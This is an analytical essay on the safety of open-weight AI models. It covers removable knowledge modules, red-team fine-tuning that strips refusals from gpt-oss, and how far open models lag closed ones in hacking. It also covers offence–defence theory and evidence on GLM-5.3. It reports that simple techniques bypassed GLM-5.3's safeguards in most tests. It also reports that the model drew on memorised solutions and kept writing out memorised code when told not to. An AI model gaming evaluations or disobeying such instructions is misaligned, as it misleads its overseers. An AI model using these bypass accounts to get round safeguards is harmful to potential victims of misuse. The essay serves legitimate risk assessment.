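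Before an open release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules from the files rather than just switch them off, because a user could switch them back on by setting m to 1. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers and offer it to vetted customers.

The researchers first tried GRAM on children's stories, treating topics such as alien encounters as sensitive. They measured how well each model predicted the text, then reported how far through its training an ordinary model was when it did equally well. A score of 0.61 means 61% of the way through. The table compares GRAM with models trained separately on filtered data.

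| Kind of story | GRAM | Separate filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Sensitive topics the developer kept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| A topic the developer removed (deadlines) | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The score for the removed topic is still fairly high because much of predicting a story depends on ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which a model can learn from any other story.

With real material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, GRAM again nearly matched filtering. It produced five versions of the model in one training run, while filtering needed five runs. GRAM also did better when half the documents had no labels, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects against 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). Filtering had left the unlabelled virology papers in the training data as general text. GRAM's virology module had already begun to specialise,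 and Roland and colleagues think it absorbed much of the knowledge in those papers.

Roland and colleagues also trained models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both GRAM and filtering, larger models fell further behind on the removed subjects. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, while the extra ability of larger models depends more on specialist texts. If so, filtering becomes more effective as models grow, even though refusal training then has more to conceal.

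These results are promising, but the attacks were mild. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as their largest model. They measured how well the models predicted text and did not test them on dangerous tasks. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. GRAM leaves the core able to read and reason, so attackers could probably get around it by supplying the missing information, as they can with filtering.

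### Testing a deliberately modified copy

A developer who doesn't expect its safeguards to last can ask how much harm the model could do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI considered an attacker who had skilled staff, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues then took the role of that attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods.

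They first made a copy that almost never refused, with no loss of general ability. To improve its biology skills, they trained it further on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser for research. For hacking, they trained a copy on 264 practice challenges in which the model has to break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden string.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the biology copy with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below that level. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the copy beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. The two were about equal on outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio. The copy found fewer errors in laboratory procedures than human experts did.

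The hacking copy barely improved. In five simulated computer networks, neither it nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Most of its mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches too early, had little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before that.

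OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers concluded gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, which contributed to the decision to release it. The model passed because its abilities were limited. Its safeguards had failed completely, and a more capable model with equally weak safeguards would not have passed. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

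A test like this can also underestimate the danger. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and a limited set of training examples, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A well-funded attacker might do better on all three. The result is therefore a minimum estimate of the worst case, but it is far more informative than a test of the model as shipped.

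Few developers report testing their open models with the safeguards removed. In July 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done so. As of March 2026, *Open Technical Problems* described gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### What would settle the question

*Open Technical Problems* accepts that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard. The practical aim is to make this too expensive for most people, but it is unclear whether anyone can achieve that. Even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder when the data includes many languages, images and video, and a model might still gain a dangerous ability by combining information from documents that each look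 harmless. There is also no standard set of attacks for testing safeguards, so a model that one team calls "tamper-resistant" may be much easier to modify than one that another team describes the same way.

A convincing test would start with a model near the frontier, trained with filtering or removable modules. Outside teams would attack it with a realistic budget, good specialist data and a search tool. The testers would also need two comparisons: the same model with the dangerous knowledge left in, and people attempting the same tasks using only search engines and models anyone can already download. The first comparison would take much less compute with GRAM, since one training run produces both versions.

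A model's safeguards would have survived in any sense that matters if attackers put a million dollars' worth of effort into modifying it and ended up no better off than people without the model, but not if they recovered most of the missing ability for a few thousand dollars. The answer could easily differ between subjects. Safeguards look more likely to survive in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised, than in cybersecurity, where a model that can write and repair code already has many of the skills needed to attack software.

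## How much risk does one more open release add?

A model whose safeguards attackers can remove is dangerous to the extent that it lets them do harm they could not already do. Someone who already has a good hacking model gains little from another that is no better. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method, and a US government review of open models used the idea later that year. Many of the paper's 25 authors were academics, while others worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla.

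### The six steps

The table shows how Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to two kinds of misuse in February 2024.

| Step | Searching software for flaws to exploit | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: who would do what, and with what resources | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
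| Existing risk | Attackers have long had free tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, pay people to report flaws and protect systems in layers | Platforms remove known images, but the tools run on home computers |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Many cases; people fine-tune open models to depict a particular person |
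| Ease of new defence | Fairly easy, since models also help defenders find flaws | Hard, since the models are already on people's own devices |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them | Some misuse will move to encrypted or anonymous services |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) concluded that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws and considerable risk when used to make fake intimate images. A developer cannot recall released weights in either case, so irreversibility alone does not show how much risk a release adds.

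Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six did not show that open models had increased the risk, though their findings may still be correct. For example, an open model may describe a dangerous virus accurately, but public websites do too. Two studies from 2024 found that a language model did not significantly improve people's access to such information compared with the internet alone.

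These judgements go out of date quickly. By autumn 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on its own, so the evidence in the software column no longer holds. The assumption that defenders have better tools is now valid only while the best closed models stay ahead.

### Choosing a baseline

The same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on what it is compared with. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, days before Moonshot published its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and with the leading US models.

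One test was ExploitBench, in which a model receives 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and builds the most powerful attack it can from each. The other was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

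The ExploitBench average for the US models comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Those models also ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, but four publicly released closed models had already done so.

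Kimi K3 added nothing to what the US models could already do. But the testers had switched off the US developers' outer safeguards to measure full ability, and the public versions have them on. For an attacker whom those safeguards stop, the relevant comparison is with GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 was clearly better than that model. An attacker who can get round the safeguards gains less from Kimi K3. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, so a fair baseline, which the joint assessment did not include, would be the public version of a closed model together with known ways of evading its safeguards.

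The added risk also depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, because early access to a closed model gives defenders a head start on repairs. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The shorter the lag, the more of those flaws will still be unrepaired when anyone can download an equivalent model. If an open model were more capable than every closed one, defenders would have no head start. Tse and colleagues reserve their most intensive testing for that case.

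### Measuring the lag in hacking

AISI published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. It tested models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

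The short tasks test separate skills, whereas The Last Ones also requires a model to plan and keep going. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

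AISI summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On the long test, this range describes only the better of the two open models. AISI gives that test less weight because it has few such networks and a stalled model may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

CAISI reached a similar figure for GLM-5.2 with a different method. It combined several benchmarks using item response theory, a technique from exam design that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50% chance would rise to about 91%. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 in hacking, a lag of about four months, and one from December 2025 in general ability, a lag of about six months.

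A study that measured task length also found a lag within AISI's range. Security professionals estimated how long hacking tasks would take an expert, and the researchers found the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. According to 4o4-ai's account of a newsletter by Jack Clark, GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind by this measure.

In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in hacking. AISI cautioned in July that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat those advances, but they soon did. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) placed GLM-5.3, an open model, where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Their report, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, was published for Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines hacking benchmarks into a single index.

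The newest result, from December, is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI built new simulated networks with stronger defences, and on three of them Moonshot's latest open-weight model matched a closed model from June. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July while open models had become more capable.

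### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag in general ability are often shorter than those for hacking. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time from when a public closed model first reached each major open model's score on a general index to when the open model's weights came out. Most lags fell between two and six months. The table compares these estimates with those for hacking.

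| Source | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long network attack | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking benchmarks | About 4 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Several hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three defended networks | About 5 |
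| Epoch AI, May | Leading open models | General ability | 4 |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 2 |

CAISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in other areas. The size of the gap seems to depend at least as much on the choice of tests as on the subject. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that it is a mistake to compare models of different ages on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once most models score close to full marks, an old test can no longer separate them. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 99% on a set of school mathematics problems and Mythos Preview nearly 100%, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

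Another advantage of private tests is that developers cannot have trained on the answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

The measured lag also depends on the date of counting. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed model it had matched when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither model had changed. The figure at release measures how long defenders had to prepare, while the later one measures how far behind the best open model is now and grows every day until a better open model comes out. Both figures leave out models that the laboratories had built but not yet released.

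These tests are easier than many real targets. The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms, and every simulated network contains a route that an attacker can follow. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and a criminal group could fine-tune one for hacking. Kimi K3's overall score is especially uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2's score on that benchmark was 21% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later, so differences of a few points may mean little.

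A reasonable summary of the estimates is that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. The estimates are too rough to show whether the lag is shrinking from quarter to quarter, but AISI's figures suggest it is shorter than in 2025.

### What an attack costs

A release can also add risk by making an existing kind of attack cheaper. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, but repeating the attempt may achieve nothing if the model cannot get past a certain step.

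AISI made a fairer cost comparison using only short tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so actual costs may differ from these list prices. In the December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 each (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

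These savings matter most for attacks on many targets that are each worth little to the attacker. A state intelligence service would hardly notice the difference between $1 and $85.

### An illustration of what the lag is worth

The figures in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a new closed model reveals flaws in a large number of systems, and defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. If the lag is L months and the time to fix half is H months, the share still exposed when an equally capable open model arrives is

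exposed share = (1/2)^(L/H)

| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | Exposed after a 4-month lag | Exposed after a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 25% |
| 6 months | 63% | 50% |

In this example, halving the repair time would protect more of the systems (23% to 25%) than delaying the open model by two more months (13% to 15%).

The formula also gives the marginal effect of one developer's decision to withhold a model. Suppose the share of systems still exposed halves every three months, and the developer is ready to publish at month six, when 25% are exposed. If a rival will publish an equally capable model two months later anyway, withholding the first model delays attackers until month eight, when 16% are exposed, and so protects 9% of the systems. If the rival's model is already available, withholding protects none.

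Real defenders work at different speeds. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware crew changes its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Suppose half of all systems belong to quick organisations, which fix half of their remaining exposed systems every month, and the rest belong to slow ones, which take a year to fix half of theirs. After four months 43% of all systems are still exposed, and after six months 36%. By then almost all of the exposed systems belong to the slow organisations, which a somewhat longer lag would barely help.

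The example assumes that defenders know about the flaws from the first day and that a fix protects a system immediately. In practice, defenders still have to repair the flaws they know about. A published repair can also guide attackers before users install it, as *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed with GLM-5.3 and Firefox.

An exposed system may also never be attacked. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that if Mythos Preview had become public in April, security incidents would have increased as existing trends accelerated, without a sudden change in kind. He treated warnings of unprecedented harm from current open models as a prediction that events could prove wrong. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely kept this view but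 admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that an attacker with a working browser exploit still has to get victims to visit a malicious page.

### Small additions that accumulate

Critics can accept all of this and still object that marginal risk is the wrong thing to measure. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 7%, the total almost doubles, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little.

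Open models became much better at attacking networks over five months in 2026, though each step was modest compared with what was already available. In June the best open model stalled, on average, about a third of the way through an undefended network. In July Kimi K3 got about halfway and once reached the end. By November its successor could match a recent closed model on networks with real defences. A small improvement can also matter a great deal by itself, because an attack that fails at step 31 may be worth far less than one that succeeds at step 32.

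Supporters of the method can reply that a developer controls only its own release. Withholding one model does not remove the others, and it deprives researchers and defenders of a useful tool. Defences also improve between releases, as organisations repair systems and upgrade their own tools. Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the latest models, including hypothetical ones, so an evaluator could compare each new model both with what is available now and with the open models of a fixed date, such as January 2026.

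This is a good answer for a single developer but a weaker one for a government, whose rules can affect many releases at once. A government should ask how much risk a whole series of releases adds, which could be a lot even if each release adds little. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge related limits in their method, which does not compare risks with benefits, cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of, and does not ensure that developers and others coordinate.

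Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on the day of release cannot show how much harm will follow, because others will fine-tune the model and build on it. They suggest "delta evaluation triggers", which are changes that would prompt a new assessment. This cannot undo the release, but it can be used to warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model.

### Measuring the addition directly

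Capability lag is only a proxy for marginal risk, because it shows when an open model reaches a given score but not how much more harm people can do with it. A randomised trial would measure that more directly. Researchers could recruit people with moderate technical skill and ask them to break into realistic test networks with active defenders. One group would use ordinary hacking tools and the best open model already available. A second group would have the same tools and model plus a leading closed model with its public safeguards on, and a third would have them plus the new open model with its refusals removed. The researchers would compare how many people in each group succeeded, how long they took and what they spent.

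If the third group did no better than the others, the release would add little for that kind of attacker. If it did much better than both, the fact that attackers can already use existing open models or closed ones would not be a good argument for publishing. The trial would need to be repeated with professional attackers, who might gain less because they can do more without help, or more because they know how to use the model well. Keeping one group on the same old tools in every trial would show how the gains from successive releases accumulate.

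Researchers would still need evidence from real attacks, because a test network cannot show how many people would choose to attack or how quickly hospitals and small firms repair their systems. Repair times are easier to measure, since security companies can scan the internet for machines running outdated software. Identifying the model an attacker used is much harder, and if the model was open, investigators may have to seize the attacker's machines.

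## Do attackers or defenders gain more from open models?

Anyone can use a new hacking model to find software flaws to repair or exploit. The danger of a release therefore depends partly on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a widely held technology helps attackers or defenders more. Computer security specialists argued about a similar question for decades before open-weight models existed, because publishing a program's source code also helps both sides.

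### Anderson's symmetry result

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that under ideal conditions openness makes no difference in the long run. He starts with a large program that contains many bugs. If one random test has probability ε of triggering a particular bug, the probability that the bug is still undiscovered after t tests is e^(−εt).

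Obscure bugs far outnumber obvious ones. Anderson's analysis implies that the number of bugs with a rate near ε is roughly k/ε, where k depends on the initial quality of the code. If developers remove each bug as they find it, the chance that the next test finds another is the sum of the rates of the bugs that remain:

E(t) = ∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k/t

Ten times as much testing makes the next failure ten times rarer.

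Now suppose the developer hides the source code, and that this makes an hour of searching λ times less productive for everyone. After t hours, defenders have done the equivalent of only t/λ tests, so they have left more bugs behind, and each further test finds one with probability λk/t. But an attacker also gets through only 1/λ tests an hour. The attacker's chance of success per hour is

(1/λ) × (λk/t) = k/t

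which is the same as before, because λ cancels out.

For example, suppose k is 1 and defenders search for 10,000 hours. With the source code open, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a remaining bug. If hiding the code makes searching ten times harder, the defenders' 10,000 hours achieve only what 1,000 hours would with open code. But the attacker also works ten times more slowly, so finding a remaining bug still takes about 10,000 hours.

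Anderson was writing about the code under attack. An open-weight model is more often a tool for searching code, but his formula can be extended to that case. Suppose a new model makes searching s times faster, and defenders have used it for u hours on top of their earlier t hours without it. An attacker with the same model then needs about

(t + su) / (sk) hours

With k = 1, t = 10,000 and s = 100, the attacker's search time falls from 10,000 hours to 100 on the day of release. Defenders then have to search with the model for 9,900 hours to bring it back to 10,000. If they could do this before the release, attackers would gain nothing from it. On these assumptions, a powerful search tool released without that head start helps attackers first and defenders later.

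### Where the symmetry fails

Anderson did not think real systems were symmetrical. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson (2005) recalled that the theorem had caused consternation because people took it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. He had meant it to direct attention to the conditions that break the symmetry, and several of his assumptions often fail:

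- Defenders fix each bug as soon as they find it. Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time someone reported them.
- The maker wants to fix the bugs. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and its departments spent the whole period arguing over which of them was to blame.
- Both sides search at random. In practice attackers can concentrate on one neglected component, while defenders have to protect everything.
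- Defenders all contribute. Many users would rather wait for someone else to look for bugs and report them.
- Defenders find the bugs that matter. Suppose a system has a million bugs and each takes a billion hours to find. An attacker will come across one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, and has only a 0.1% chance of removing the one the attacker found.

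Most of these failures favour attackers. One exception is a company's reluctance to repair a flaw, which the threat of publication can overcome. AI could also reduce some of the defenders' disadvantages. A model can examine components that volunteers find too dull to read, and a defender with enough computing power can search far more of the code than before.

### When lessons from software apply

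In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire separated how much a disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders, two questions that people often merge. He used the answers to distinguish four cases.

| | Attackers gain little | Attackers gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders gain a lot | Source code that attackers can already probe at will | Warnings that companies share about a current attack |
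| Defenders gain little | Facts that everyone already knows | The plan of a military operation |

Swire argued that secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden pit may stop the first soldiers who cross a field, but not later ones who know where it is. Secrecy protects less when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Attackers can easily do all of this with software, so hiding how a program works usually gives weak protection.

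A capable open-weight model belongs in the top right of the table, because attackers and defenders both gain a lot from it. Swire's argument against secrecy is weaker for such a model, because an attacker can learn how a hidden program behaves by probing it but cannot reconstruct a frontier model's weights from failed attacks.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe made the more general objection in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that AI researchers had borrowed the case for publication from computer security without checking whether it applied. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because one team can write a fix that everyone can copy. Many misuses of AI have no such fix; for example, no update can make people immune to convincing lies.

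According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the effect of publication depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and how well they can use it. It also depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether an effective one exists and how easily it spreads. By these criteria, biology looks much less favourable for open models than hacking, which is one of the most favourable cases because defenders can repair most software flaws once they know about them.

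### Evidence from GLM-5.3

The best evidence on hacking concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 and released as open weights after a short delay. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported that it had used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old. SC Media describes 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium to high severity, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes over 1,000 as critical and high, so the number of dangerous flaws is unclear.

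Unchecked vulnerability counts can also mislead. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that CyberGym's researchers, who were building a hacking benchmark, started with 759 crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws after checking by hand. That exercise was different from Z.ai's, and Z.ai may have checked its findings more carefully before counting them.

GLM-5.3 seems better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. According to Z.ai's figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly ahead of Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

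Outside testers broadly confirmed this level of ability. On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own ExploitBench results on 30 October, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave the model 13 simulated attacks with several dependent stages. In the study Anthropic published in September, Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview at building working browser exploits.

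| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts | About 9.8 out of 16 | None on the same terms |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, one attempt per task | 8.34 out of 16 | GLM-5.2: 3.37; Claude Opus 4.8: 5.22 |
| Irregular | 13 multi-stage attacks | Completed 3 at least once | Irregular's best result for an open-weight model |
| Fasano and colleagues | Working browser exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 |

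The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first trial GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, far below its predecessor. The testers read the logs and found that the model had never submitted anything for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that control how the software passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 8.34. A careless tester could have declared the model harmless after the first trial, even though an attacker would have had good reason to keep adjusting the settings.

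In the second trial, GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of attack in eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The institute warned that it had tested the JavaScript engine alone, without the other protections of a real browser, so these attacks would not by themselves give someone control of a computer. The flaws were also public, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included solutions.

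Irregular found direct evidence of that second problem in a separate test, in which it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model's memory of the original code had helped it. When told not to write out memorised code, the model repeatedly did so anyway. Its scores may therefore overstate how well it finds flaws in unfamiliar private software, though much of the world's important software is open source.

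### How easily the safeguards fail

The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and software to monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the simulated test. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular's testers met no refusals.

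Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose which techniques to try. But CAISI and the Japanese institute, neither of which sells models, confirm that GLM-5.3 is highly capable, and Irregular's experience is consistent with weak safeguards. Anthropic's commercial interest gives more reason to doubt its conclusion that the model "significantly increase[s]" what malicious actors can do, because that also depends on how defenders respond. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from the model too.

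### Project Glasswing and the time repairs take

Through Project Glasswing, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations, which searched their own and other important software. The extension of Anderson's formula supports giving defenders this kind of head start.

The 2,436 vulnerabilities that Z.ai found show that a developer of open models can do the same kind of work. But Z.ai announced those findings before it published the weights, so they are evidence that capable models help defenders, not that open release does. Both companies could have found and reported the flaws without publishing a model.

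Open release mainly helps defenders who were not selected for early access. Z.ai argues that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have such tools too, and it offers to scan volunteers' projects for bugs. Hugging Face was one such defender, and needed an open model to investigate July's intrusion. It is harder to say whether there are many others, because a team also needs the time and skill to act on what a model finds.

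Finding a flaw is only the beginning of a repair:

1. Someone confirms that the flaw is real and reports it to the people who maintain the software.
2. The maintainers work out the cause, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else.
3. They publish the fix, and makers of other products that contain the software include it in their own updates.
4. Each organisation finds out which of its machines are affected, tests the update and installs it, often at a time when it can afford to switch the machines off.

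A model can speed up the first two steps but helps much less with the last, which thousands of organisations have to carry out separately. An attacker needs only one working exploit and a target that has not installed the update. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 took just under two hours per task on average, at an estimated cost of $16.57.

For this reason, Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected the near-term danger to come mostly from flaws that defenders knew about but had not yet fixed. Discovering many flaws at once can temporarily increase this danger if maintainers publish fixes faster than users can install them, because attackers can use the fixes to locate the flaws.

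Some equipment may stay vulnerable for years. An industry specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap offensive models to do the most damage to devices such as security cameras, door controls and heating systems, which organisations rarely update and sometimes do not know they own.

Open models could at least help defenders decide which flaws to fix first. Defenders already use severity scores, lists of flaws that criminals have exploited, and estimates of which flaws criminals will exploit next. Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes adding a record of the flaws that open-weight models have exploited in tests. A company could then prioritize a flaw that GLM-5.3 can exploit but GLM-5.2 could not. The institute has not yet tested whether such a record would improve decisions.

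### Attacks that used open models

Investigators have documented few attacks with open-weight models, and fewer in which the model clearly made a difference. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware it linked to the Russian group APT28. LameHug sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands it returned. An ordinary programmer could have written those commands in advance. The attackers also used a copy of the model hosted online, so the host could have blocked their access.

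A month later the security company ESET announced it had found the first ransomware to use an AI model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype made by researchers at New York University.

More recent reports give less detail. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions a case in which attackers ran an open-weight model on cloud computers they had hijacked. Axios reported in August 2026 that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. The attack may not have used an open-weight model, since open-source agent software can also run on a closed one.

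In June, before GLM-5.3 came out, analysts told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malware they had seen in real use were still poor (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects this to change. He argues that no single task holds criminal groups back, but that private agents could help them with many tasks at once. In his account, a few people could supervise teams of agents that break into networks and spread through them.

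Saxe's examples of attackers already working this way come from Anthropic, which found criminals and spies using Claude, a closed model. The better-documented cases may involve closed models largely because the developers of those models can see users' requests. The small number of known attacks with open models is therefore weak evidence that few have happened. It is somewhat better evidence that open models had not caused a large increase in successful attacks, since victims notice many successful attacks whatever tools the attackers used.

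### Why biology may be different

In the statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei worried that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. He thinks a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take several years even in the best case. He compares that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines.

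The difference is partly that software defences spread more easily than medical ones. Once someone has written a software fix, copying it costs almost nothing. A vaccine has to pass trials before factories make it and health workers give it to people one at a time. Early warning of a dangerous virus therefore helps less than early warning of a software flaw, and people may die before any defence is ready.

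Sceptics reply that attackers face physical obstacles too. A hacker can run an attack written by a model and try again within minutes. Someone making a biological weapon has to obtain materials, do skilled laboratory work that is hard to learn from text, and deliver the weapon. They may fail or attract attention at any step. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but investigators know of no one who died in its anthrax or botulinum attacks.

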